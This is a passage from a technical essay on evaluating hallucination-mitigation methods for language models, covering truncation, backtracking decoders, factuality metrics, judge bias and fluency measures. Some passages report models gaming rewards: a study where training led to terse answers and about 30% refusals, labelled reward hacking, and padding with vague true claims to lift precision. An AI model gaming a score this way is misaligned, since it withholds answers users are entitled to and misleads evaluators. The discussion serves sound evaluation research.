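For token-level cuts, whether to keep or drop the unfinished sentence is a separate setting that can change the score. An evaluator who keeps the fragment should say how the scorer treats it. For example, a claim extractor might discard "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in" as incomplete, even though it contains a true claim.

A notice such as "The rest of this answer was unreliable" shows the reader that something is missing. An automatic grader might count the notice as a claim or treat the whole answer as a refusal, so the evaluator should remove it before scoring factuality. In reasoning tasks, the added text can affect the result directly. *ROM* appended its final-answer cue to complete, uncut reasoning, and accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. This change is small compared with the system's best gains, but if only one method in a comparison receives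 the cue, an evaluator could mistake the cue's effect for an effect of the cut.

### What truncation did to short answers

The abstention experiment by Obeso and colleagues used the rule in its most severe form. Their system halted and abstained on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as soon as any token's score passed the threshold. Truncation and abstention are nearly the same for an answer with one claim, because cutting the claim leaves nothing useful, but they would differ greatly for a biography.

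The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy covers only the questions the system attempted. The last column, accuracy times attempt rate, is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on attempted questions | Attempt rate | Correct answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% → 48.8% | 10.1% → 2.2% | 20 → 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9% → 50.4% | 76.1% → 19.1% | 212 → 96 |
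| Mistral-Small-24B | 18.6% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 7.6% | 55 → 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% → 23.2% | 59.8% → 9.2% | 54 → 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.5% → 11.3% | 79.4% → 11.2% | 44 → 13 |

Accuracy roughly doubled or more than doubled on every model. The system withheld 80–87% of the wrong answers, but it also withheld 46–71% of the correct ones. This loss was worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, where most of the remaining answers were still wrong.

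The same threshold produced different trade-offs on the five models, which is a good reason to tune it separately for each. Raising it would let through more correct answers, but also more wrong ones. No threshold could yield more correct answers than vanilla generation, because a rule that only withholds answers can't correct them. Always-backtrack could correct some wrong answers.

### Always-backtrack

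This rule needs to remember what it has already tried.

```
text = ""
rejected = {}                    # tokens already tried after each prefix
steps = 0
while text is unfinished:
    steps = steps + 1
    if steps > limit:
        return fallback(prompt)
    token = next_token(prompt, text, excluding rejected[text])
    if token exists and detector(prompt, text + token) <= threshold:
        text = text + token
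    else:
        text, removed = go_back(text + token)
        add the first token of removed to rejected[text]
return text
```

`go_back` can delete one token, a phrase or a whole sentence. If it deletes too little, the model may face the same problem again. After "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in", almost any natural continuation is a year, so a model that doesn't know the year has to guess. Going back to "Physics" would let it end the sentence there. Going back to the start of the biography would also work, but the model would have to write the true claim about Warsaw again and might get it wrong.

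The list of rejected tokens is essential under greedy decoding. Deleting text returns the model to an earlier prefix with the same prompt, so the most probable token is the same as before and the model writes "1905" again. Going back further doesn't help, since the model would reproduce the whole passage. Apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, every retry would give the same result. Without the list, an always-backtrack baseline would perform badly for a reason unrelated to backtracking, and almost any learned policy would beat it.

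Sampling can escape the loop without a ban, but not reliably. Suppose the model gives "1905" a probability of 70%, "1903" 20% and other years 10%. Three independent retries would all produce "1905" about a third of the time. With "1905" banned, greedy decoding chooses "1903" at the first retry. If the model had instead given 20% to "1904" and 10% to "1903", greedy decoding would choose "1904", another false date that the detector would have to catch.

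A ban also makes false alarms worse. If the detector flags the correct date of the chemistry prize and the rule bans "1911", the model can no longer write the right year at that point, though a sampled retry without a ban might have restored it. Bans also become less precise the further back the rule goes. If the rule goes back to the start of the sentence and bans its first word, "She", the model can still repeat the wrong year by writing "Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905". A rule that goes back a sentence may do better to sample a new sentence without a ban and let the detector reject any repeat of the error.

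Finally, always-backtrack needs a retry limit and a fallback for when it reaches that limit. The fallback could be to return the vanilla answer, truncate at the last unflagged point, or abstain. This choice can affect the score a lot because it applies to the cases that were hardest for the rule. If the rule abstains on 20% of prompts, some of the apparent benefit of backtracking comes from answering fewer prompts. An evaluator should report how many prompts reach the fallback, and use the same fallback when the learned policy runs out of retries. Retries can also waste tokens. In *MEMENTO*, the agent trained by reinforcement learning retried in 18.9% of its runs and rarely recovered, yet the retries used 43% of its tokens.

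### CoBa, an early version of the rule

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, tested almost exactly this procedure under the name CoBa. Their basic detector flags a token when its probability falls below a threshold, 0.2 for the model Flan-T5 XL and 0.3 for LLaMA. A second version, CoBa-d, also flags a token when its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) is too far from the embeddings of all the tokens in the source document.

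CoBa's main example uses a document about living with a dog. The model writes "I live in", although the document doesn't mention a place. Every possible next token then has a probability below 0.2, so CoBa deletes "in", records it as rejected and tries "with", which leads to "I live with my dog". This is a depth-first search. CoBa tries the alternatives at one position, and if none is acceptable, it deletes the previous token and tries the alternatives there.

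With this detector, the search often moves back quickly. Greedy decoding tries the most probable token first, so if that token is below the threshold, all the others are too. At a threshold of 0.2, no position can have more than five acceptable tokens, since their probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

Liu and colleagues capped the search at ten times the maximum output length, or 2,000 steps for their 200-token maximum, counting both forward and backward steps. At the cap, CoBa turns off backtracking and writes the summary with greedy decoding. Fewer than 3% of summaries reached the cap at moderate thresholds, so the fallback had little influence on the results.

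The table gives AlignScore results for Flan-T5 on three collections of news articles. AlignScore is a learned measure of how well a source document supports a summary, and higher is better. Lookahead is a competing method that drafts the rest of the summary for each of several candidate tokens, then chooses one.

| Decoder | Newsroom | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.706 |
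| Nucleus sampling with CoBa | 0.800 | 0.730 | 0.857 |
| Greedy | 0.765 | 0.723 | 0.840 |
| Greedy with Lookahead at every token | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.874 |
| Greedy with CoBa | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.869 |
| Greedy with CoBa-d | 0.865 | 0.791 | 0.884 |

CoBa improved on greedy decoding in all three collections, and CoBa-d also beat Lookahead, which was more than ten times slower. Summary lengths were similar across decoders, so shorter summaries don't explain the improvement.

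CoBa's gains over greedy decoding, 0.029 to 0.056 for the basic version, are better evidence for backtracking than its much larger gains over nucleus sampling. On XSum, CoBa raised the nucleus sampling score by 0.185, but switching to greedy decoding without CoBa raised it by 0.178. The similarity is unsurprising, because rejecting low-probability tokens makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

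CoBa-d's higher scores need some caution too. Its distance test favors words close to those in the source, and a summary that copies more of the source will tend to look better supported. In a sweep of the distance threshold on Newsroom, the scores at the chosen setting also match the main results to three decimal places, which suggests that the researchers tuned and evaluated on the same summaries. The choice of threshold probably made little difference, because the curve was nearly flat around that setting.

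On LLaMA, basic CoBa raised AlignScore by only 0.002 to 0.014. Liu and colleagues say the gain was smaller because LLaMA's summaries were more faithful to begin with. But on Newsroom and CNN/DailyMail, LLaMA's greedy summaries had lower AlignScores than Flan-T5's, although they were also much longer, which complicates the comparison. The gain may instead have been smaller because token probability predicts hallucination less well in LLaMA.

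Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they discovered a very similar method, published by King and colleagues in 2022, only after finishing CoBa. None of the baselines in the CoBa experiment applied a different action, such as truncation, to CoBa's flags, and that comparison matters most for a learned policy.

### What later methods changed

Later systems kept the basic idea but made different choices about distance, retries and fallback.

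| Method | What it rewrites | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBa (2023) | The last token, then earlier ones if necessary | Ten times the maximum length | Greedy decoding without detection |
| HALLUCANA (2024) | Nothing: it explores up to eight tokens ahead before choosing | Three candidates at each uncertain step | A full stop |
| Token-Guard (2026) | Three tokens around the weakest one | Three local tries and two global rounds | "Cannot answer" |

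HALLUCANA tries out continuations and discards the bad ones before they enter the answer. If all three candidates score too low, it writes a full stop, which ends the sentence rather than the whole answer. It can also abstain before writing anything.

In the main test, with the model Falcon-7b-instruct, 25.4% of the facts in greedy biographies had support, against 36.0% with the full system, which answered for only 56.3% of the people. With the checks during writing but no abstention beforehand, 30.9% of the facts had support and the system answered for 75.4% of the people. Plain beam search reached 29.9% support while answering for 94.2%, so on this measure the checks during writing added little beyond what changing the decoder could achieve. They did produce longer biographies, with 14.0 facts on average against 11.7. Li and colleagues did not measure fluency, which a forced full stop could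 easily harm.

*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) keeps the text that follows the tokens it rewrites. This saves computation, but the later text may still depend on the deleted error. For example, if a model changes "1905" to "1903" but keeps "two years after finishing her doctorate", that phrase no longer fits the date.

Token-Guard raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score across seven datasets, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 28.3 to 51.0. The best rival method reached 34.7. The gain can't be attributed to rewriting alone, because Token-Guard also filters candidate tokens and reassembles segments of the answer. Word overlap is also only an indirect measure of hallucination.

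### Does the choice of action matter?

A fair comparison of two actions has to apply both to the same flags. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, did this with a model that answers questions from 100 retrieved passages. Their detector flags an answer if its exact words don't appear in any passage. The system then either drops the answer, leaving an empty string, or replaces it with a phrase identified in the passages from the model's attention. Both actions happen after the model has finished its short answer.

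The table shows the percentage of BART-large's answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. "Joint" marks a version with extra training to make its attention point to the right phrase. The last column estimates, from the other figures, how many flagged answers were correct before and after replacement.

| Dataset and model | Original | Drop | Replace | Correct flagged answers, before → after |
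|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.25 | 58.00 | 58.59 | 8 → 19 |
| Natural Questions, joint | 59.18 | 58.87 | 59.55 | 10 → 22 |
| TriviaQA | 79.42 | 76.28 | 77.81 | 313 → 152 |
| TriviaQA, joint | 80.03 | 76.60 | 80.52 | 342 → 391 |

Dropping an answer could never raise the score here, because an empty string never matches an accepted answer and withholding a false answer earns no credit. It lowers the score only when the dropped answer was correct, so the loss equals the number of false alarms. On Natural Questions there were very few, and the original and either action differ by about ten correct answers out of 3,236, which could easily be chance.

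The TriviaQA results are more informative. Dropping flagged answers removed over 300 correct ones, perhaps because a question can have several accepted answers and the passages may contain only one of them. Replacing flagged answers also lowered the score with the ordinary model but raised it with the jointly trained one. Both models used the same detector, but the quality of the repair differed. Phrases chosen by attention alone were correct on 45.8% of questions for the ordinary model and 76.1% for the jointly trained one. An evaluator therefore needs both fixed rules, because a policy's result against truncation is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good repair, and a weak repair can make truncation look better than it is.

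The step back to a sentence or line break in *ROM* is a much smaller design choice. Removing it lowered the score from 90.7% to 89.7%, the difference of three traces in 300 mentioned earlier, and the confidence interval is about five points either way. Average length also rose, from 2,412 tokens to 2,573. This is only a weak reason to prefer a clean boundary, and it comes from mathematical reasoning, where the final answer can survive an awkward cut. The damage would be more obvious in a biography that ended mid-sentence.

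*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) provides more recent evidence on ordinary text, comparing removal of an unsupported claim with rewriting it. Rewriting reduced the share of answers labelled as hallucinated, by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge model, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. All three judges detected more remaining hallucination after rewriting than after removal alone, though the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory.

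Rewriting preserved more content than removal. In one example, a claim combined an unsupported date with a supported detail. Removal deleted both, while the rewrites kept the supported detail.

In another example, the repair failed because it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. The study's measures count that sentence as retained content, although the original meaning is gone.

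## How can factuality be scored without rewarding silence?

A system that answers every prompt with "I don't know" makes no false claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this system as a degenerate case because it needs no knowledge to avoid errors. But a score that counted only hallucinations would rank it above any system that made even one false claim.

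Always-truncate benefits from the same gap, because a claim that never appears can't be false. It can benefit even with a useless detector, since models tend to put their most reliable facts first. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the later parts of biographies were less accurate for all three systems tested. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on biographies of 183 people at several lengths. At about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were true, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. In another of its experiments, the first sentences were 97.1% accurate and everything after them 90.8%, so a rule that always stopped after one sentence would look more factual than the full answer without detecting anything.

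Early mistakes could explain this decline by causing later ones, and preventing such mistakes is the main argument for intervening during generation. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put errors into the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the first sentence fell to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography stayed at 91.2%. They conclude that accuracy declines mostly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. A wrong birth date is a mild test, because few later claims depend on it. But if their conclusion holds for biographies, much of the gain from truncation could come simply from shorter answers. Cutting the vanilla answers to the same lengths without using the detector would control for this.

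### Counting claims

Min and colleagues introduced the usual way to score a long answer.

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each claim against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported claims, $S$, by the total number of claims, $n$.

The result is the factual precision, $P = S/n$, which depends on how the first step divides the text into claims. The Marie Curie biography scored 80%, with four true claims out of five. If the first step had also listed "she shared the physics prize" as a separate claim, the same text would have scored 83%, with five out of six.

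FActScore averages precision over only the prompts that a model answers, so refusals don't lower the score. In the original human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an older model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each refusal scored zero, the results would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink by about half. Min and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining or stating fewer facts can raise the score, and they left measuring recall to later work.

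### Recall against a target

Recall is hard to define for an open-ended answer because nobody has a complete list of the facts it should contain. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use a target number of facts, $K$, instead, an idea they take from an earlier evaluator called SAFE. Recall@K is the number of true claims divided by $K$, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either of them is low:

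$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

If there are no true claims, F1@K is zero. Suppose that a good answer should contain 20 facts.

| Answer | True claims | All claims | Precision | Recall@20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 14 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answer cut after five claims | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

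The cut answer has higher precision but a lower F1@20 than the full one. If $K$, the target number of facts, were seven or fewer, the cut answer would also have the higher F1@$K$, because the full answer would get no credit for its extra true claims. Bang and colleagues set $K$ to 32. An evaluator should choose $K$ before seeing the results, based on how many facts a useful answer to those prompts would contain.

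F1@K also has a bias toward guessing. As long as the number of true claims doesn't exceed $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{K+n}$$

Adding a claim raises the denominator of F1@K by 1 and, if the claim is true, the numerator by 2. The expected score therefore rises whenever the claim's chance of being true exceeds half the current F1@K, which is 35% for the full answer above. A system tuned to maximize F1@K would keep some claims that are more likely to be false than true.

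Two systems can also reach the same F1@K with different precision and recall. In *HalluLens*, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both scored about 58.5%, but Haiku had higher precision (65% against 57%) and Sonnet had higher recall (65% against 59%). Reports should therefore include both precision and recall. They should also include the refusal rate, because these scores again cover only the prompts that a model answered.

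### Short questions

When each answer contains a single claim, three measures are enough: accuracy on attempted questions, the attempt rate (also called coverage), and their product, which is the share of all questions answered correctly. These are the measures used earlier for Obeso and colleagues' abstention results.

A system can be more accurate on the questions it attempts and still answer fewer questions correctly overall. On one set of short questions in *HalluLens*, Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on 26.8% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45.2%. But Llama refused 56.8% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4.1%, so GPT-4o answered 52.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 31.6% for Llama. These figures don't show which model is better at recognizing its own errors, because GPT-4o might also have had a low error rate if it had answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident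 about.

A risk-coverage curve makes that comparison possible. The evaluator ranks the answers from least to most suspicious by the detector's score, then plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). If the detector's scores are uninformative, the curve is roughly flat, because withholding answers at random leaves the error rate unchanged on average. If the detector is perfect, the risk stays at zero until all the correct answers have been included. Two systems that abstain can be compared by their risk at the same coverage.

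Abstaining is correct when a question has no right answer. *HalluLens* asks about animals, medicines and businesses that don't exist. GPT-4o described them as real in 42.3% of cases and Llama-3.1-405B in 6.9%. A system that always abstained would score perfectly on this test but would refuse every answerable question, so an evaluator needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### A price for errors

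The best point on a curve depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Ordinary accuracy gives both zero credit, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, where $t$ is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

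$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering pays only when the system's confidence exceeds the target. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 0.67.)

Suppose that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the system withholds more answers as its detection threshold becomes stricter.

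| Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Risk | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | **60** | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 29% | 50 | **30** | −10 | −130 |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 15% | 34 | 28 | **16** | −20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold differs for each target, and complete silence is never the best option. A system that always abstained would still beat vanilla generation at the two strictest targets, so a positive score is a better minimum requirement than an improvement over vanilla.

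Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence target in the prompt to specify how cautious the model should be. In a test of mitigation, the prompt for vanilla generation needs to state the same target.

Some studies use scores that leave out coverage. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a small model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold set by the user. It reports a log-scale gain of 0.806 in the ratio of accuracy to hallucination on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If accuracy and hallucination are both measured as shares of all questions, their ratio depends only on accuracy among attempted questions. In the table above, the ratio would be 1.5 for the system that answers everything and infinite for the one that answers ten questions.

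### Pricing the claims in a long answer

The same penalty can apply to each false claim in a long answer. At a target of 0.5, the full answer with 14 true claims and six false ones scores 8, and the cut answer with five true claims scores 5. At 0.75, the full answer scores −4 and the cut one still scores 5. They tie at 0.6. Unlike F1@K, this score rewards an extra claim only if its chance of being true exceeds the stated target.

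Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report enough detail for this calculation in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models to avoid unsupported claims and published the accuracy of the claims and the average number of claims per answer. Multiplying these figures gives the average number of true claims per answer, and the rest are false. FACTS Grounding tests answers based on a supplied document, FActScore tests biographies, and LongFact tests answers to other open-ended questions. The last column gives the penalty per false claim above which training improved the total score.

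| Test and model | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 3.9 |
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 2.9 |
| FActScore, MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 0.1 |
| FActScore, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | None needed |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 2.4 |
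| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 3.2 |

Claim accuracy rose in all six cases, but the number of true claims fell in five of them. On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the drop in false claims clearly outweighed any loss of true ones. On the other two tests, it did so only if one false claim does more harm than losing about two to four true ones.

The study's main measure hides this trade-off. It counts an answer as correct if every claim in it is true. Refusals also count as correct because they contain no claims, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. Qwen3-4B's score on biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but a human check found that the trained model refused about 30% of the questions, so much of the rise may come from refusals.

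Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Their reward included a penalty for thin answers, but the penalty was at most 0.2, while one false claim lowered the reward by a full point. A brief answer therefore had a higher expected reward whenever brevity raised the chance of an error-free answer by more than 20 percentage points. They tried two alternatives. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

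### True claims that add nothing

Counting true claims also lets a system raise its score by adding claims that are true but useless. *Core* (2024) identifies two tricks that raise factual precision: stating vague facts that are bound to be true, and repeating the safest facts in different words. Such tricks can also raise F1@K. If the cut answer with five true claims added six more, such as "she was a person" and "she had a career", it would have 11 true claims out of 11 and an F1@20 of 0.71, slightly better than the full answer with 14 real facts. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique.

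*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar problem in training. Rewarding a model only for precision raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points. The model also stated more supported facts, so F1@K would probably have risen. Yet it won only 43.5% of answer-quality comparisons against the original model, and some of its facts had little to do with the question. Another version of the reward, still without a term for relevance, lowered the win rate to 36.9%. When the reward included relevance, the model won 54.4% of comparisons, and precision still improved by 23.1 points.

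Rewarding only recall also encourages padding. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts from a reward for the number of checklist items an answer covers, and adds a requirement that each part of the answer be necessary and correct.

Vagueness is harder to catch than padding. "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in the early 1900s" counts as one true claim, just like the same sentence with "in 1903", but it contains less information. Huang notes this problem with conformal factuality, a method that removes or weakens claims until the error rate meets a statistical guarantee. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining text is informative.

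Some studies score informativeness separately from truthfulness. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) does so for diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. On one model, its method raised truthfulness from 49.2% to 57.4% and informativeness from 82.0% to 89.3%, so the gain in truthfulness did not come from saying less. The paper also reports the product of the two averages, which rose from 40.3% to 51.3%, but this isn't the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If half the answers were "I don't know" and the other half were detailed falsehoods, the product would be 25%, although no answer would be both. Evaluators can measure that share directly by checking each answer for both properties.

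Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Each claim is true of one of them, so the FActScore is 100%, but the paragraph describes a person who never existed. A system that rewrites one sentence of a biography could make the same mistake, which only a reader or judge who sees the whole text would notice.

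### When the judge shares the detector's mistakes

Most of these scores come from a second language model acting as judge. If the judge resembles the detector, it will tend to miss the same false claims. Suppose an answer has 14 true claims and six false ones, and the detector flags four of the false claims and two of the true ones. Deleting the flagged claims leaves 12 true claims out of 14, so precision rises from 70% to 86%. A judge that applied the same test as the detector would reject the six flagged claims in the original answer and none in the edited one. It would report a rise from 70% to 100%, nearly twice the real gain.

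The overlap can come from using the same model, prompt or training labels, or, in reinforcement learning, from the reward. Wang and colleagues used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, both to reward their systems and to score FACTS Grounding, so some of the improvement there may reflect what that judge scores highly. On the other two tests they used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and claim accuracy still rose by 6.5 to 47.0 points, which is better evidence that the models became more accurate.

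Even an independent judge makes mistakes. In *HalluLens*, the automatic pipeline agreed with people on 76.8% of claims. If its errors were equally common on true and false claims, a real gain of 10 points would be measured as only 5.4. Accuracy also depends on the sources a judge consults. Zhao and colleagues compared three evaluators with human labels on 786 claims. FActScore, which checked only one Wikipedia page per person, agreed with people 70% of the time. SAFE, which uses web search, reached 84%, and their own evaluator, which uses both sources, reached 89%. In one example, FActScore rejected a true statement about who directed a film because the information was on the film's page instead of the actor's. A system scored by such a judge could raise its score by sticking to the kinds of facts found on a person's own page.

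Word overlap with a reference answer is a worse substitute. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ROUGE, a common overlap score, on 200 short answers, including many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. Human reviewers found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked wrong. The choice of scoring method also changed how well detectors appeared to work. With Mistral-7B on one set of questions, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUC of 0.85 under ROUGE labels and 0.58 under the judge's. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some complex detectors. Truncation changes length, so it could shift an overlap score for reasons unrelated to truth.

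An independent check therefore needs a judge from a different model family, with its own prompt, its own method of splitting claims, and evidence that the tested system didn't use. People should also label a sample of claims from each system without knowing which system wrote them. Evaluators should report the judge's agreement with these labels separately for each system, because a judge that is more lenient toward one system will create a false difference. With 200 claims per system, a measured precision of 85% has a margin of error of about five points, or more if many claims come from the same answers, so a sample of that size can confirm only a large gain.

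### Benchmarks with the answer in the prompt

A detector can also score well by learning a quirk of the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, as the study used them, put answer text directly into the model's input instead of letting the model write its own answer. The false answers were often worded differently from the true ones. On HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without using the model.

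DRIFT, one of the study's own probes, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same benchmark. Most of its apparent performance had come from the way the benchmark was built. Not every method benefited from this, as several scored near chance even with the answers in the input.

The results on freely written answers were mixed. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached 0.91. But the control based on wording scored 0.77 there in the paper's table, though the text describes it as near chance, so some of the 0.91 may come from wording. HaluBench's labels come from an automated judge. On RAGTruth, where human experts labelled answers based on retrieved documents, most scores were close to chance. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but the table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39, so the results don't show that every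 method failed.

A published AUC from such a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often a mitigation system's flags will be right. A threshold tuned on supplied answers may also produce far too many or too few flags once the model writes its own. An evaluator should measure the detector on answers generated with the same model, prompts and decoder as the main test. If the system backtracks, that sample should include rewritten passages, because the detector has to score those too.

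## How should losses in fluency and speed be measured?

An intervention can make an answer more accurate but also harder to read or slower to generate. Factuality scores don't measure either loss, because a true claim counts the same no matter how readable the answer is or how long it took.

### What interventions do to a text

An answer truncated at the end of a sentence can still be incomplete. If it begins with "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" and stops after the physics prize, the reader never learns what the other one was for. A list of five steps may end at step two, and a piece of code may lack its closing bracket.

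Backtracking usually produces a complete answer, but the new text can fit poorly with the old. Suppose the model has written "She shared the prize with two colleagues, Pierre Curie and", and the detector rejects every name it tries next. The model may finish with "Pierre Curie and others", which doesn't fit "two colleagues". It may also repeat a fact from earlier in the answer, since the detector has already accepted that fact. If the system keeps the text after the rewritten passage, as Token-Guard does, a phrase such as "the latter" may no longer refer to anything.

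A system that leaves the error in place and adds a correction deliberately shows readers where the correction begins. In the study by Prasad and colleagues, corrections open with phrases such as "actually, let me check that". Readers might welcome one such interruption but find six tiresome.

### Four measures of fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If a reference model gives each token $y_t$ the probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens is

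$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Evaluators usually treat a lower value as a sign of more fluent text. They should compute perplexity with a separate model, because the model that wrote the text will assign high probability to its own greedy output, whether or not that output is fluent.

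Even a separate model can give bad text a good score. Suppose a paragraph has a perplexity of 20, and a faulty backtracking rule makes the generator write it twice. The reference model can predict the second copy from the first, perhaps giving each token a probability of 90%. The perplexity of the whole text then falls to about 4.7, although the text is worse. Vague wording also tends to lower perplexity, while a correct but obscure name raises it.

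Perplexity has no built-in penalty for a missing ending. Every word in "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in" is likely, so the fragment can score well. One remedy is to score the end marker as an extra token, since a good model would give it a very low probability there. A single token barely changes an average over hundreds, so evaluators should report the end marker's probability separately.

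The repetition rate is the share of word sequences that have already appeared in the text. For sequences of four words, it is

$$\mathrm{rep}_4 = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct four-word sequences}}{\text{all four-word sequences}}$$

Counting repeated four-word sequences would catch the duplicated paragraph, but it would also count "the Nobel Prize in", which appears twice in the Curie biography for a good reason. It would miss other repetition. Ryu and colleagues print an example from DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts a model's early and late layers. The answer describes Iceland's school results as "consistently among the best, and first, or either first, or second", which is badly repetitive even though no four-word sequence occurs twice. Short texts also have fewer chances to repeat anything, so truncation tends to lower the repetition rate without improving the writing.

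In a blind pairwise comparison, a person or a judge model reads two answers to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and picks the better one. This can catch problems that no formula covers, such as an abrupt change of subject. But "better" mixes fluency with accuracy, length and detail, so a truncated answer could lose because it is short, and a clumsy repair could win because it is correct. To measure fluency, evaluators should ask which answer reads more smoothly and tell the judge to ignore accuracy. Blinding can also fail if frequent corrections within an answer reveal which system wrote it.

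Human raters can instead score each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Some raters are stricter than others, so each rater should score answers from every system. The mean score also changes little when a few answers become much worse. If 3% of answers drop from 5 to 1, it falls by only 0.12. It is more informative to have raters mark specific faults, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions, repetition and abrupt joins, and to report how many answers have each one.

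### Scoring the text around each intervention

Averaging over a long answer can hide damage in one part of it. Suppose a 500-token answer has a perplexity of 10, and an intervention raises the perplexity of the 20 tokens around it to 100. The whole answer's perplexity rises only to about 11. Evaluators should therefore score the text around each intervention as well as the whole answer. For backtracking, a reasonable window is the rewritten passage plus the sentence on either side. For truncation, it is the last sentence and the end marker.

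The windows of text around a detector's flags need their own perplexity baseline. Detectors often flag names and dates, which are hard to predict, so perplexity there would be high even if the system did nothing. Running the same detector on vanilla answers, without acting on its flags, gives comparable windows.

Scoring the whole answer is still necessary, because an intervention can cause damage long after the join.

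### Side-effect checks on a trained system

Prasad and colleagues built RLFR, which trains a model to correct or retract claims that a probe flags. They checked its side effects in several ways, but most of the checks used text that contained no corrections.

| Check | Original model | RLFR | Were corrections in RLFR's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 63.6 | 63.4 | No |
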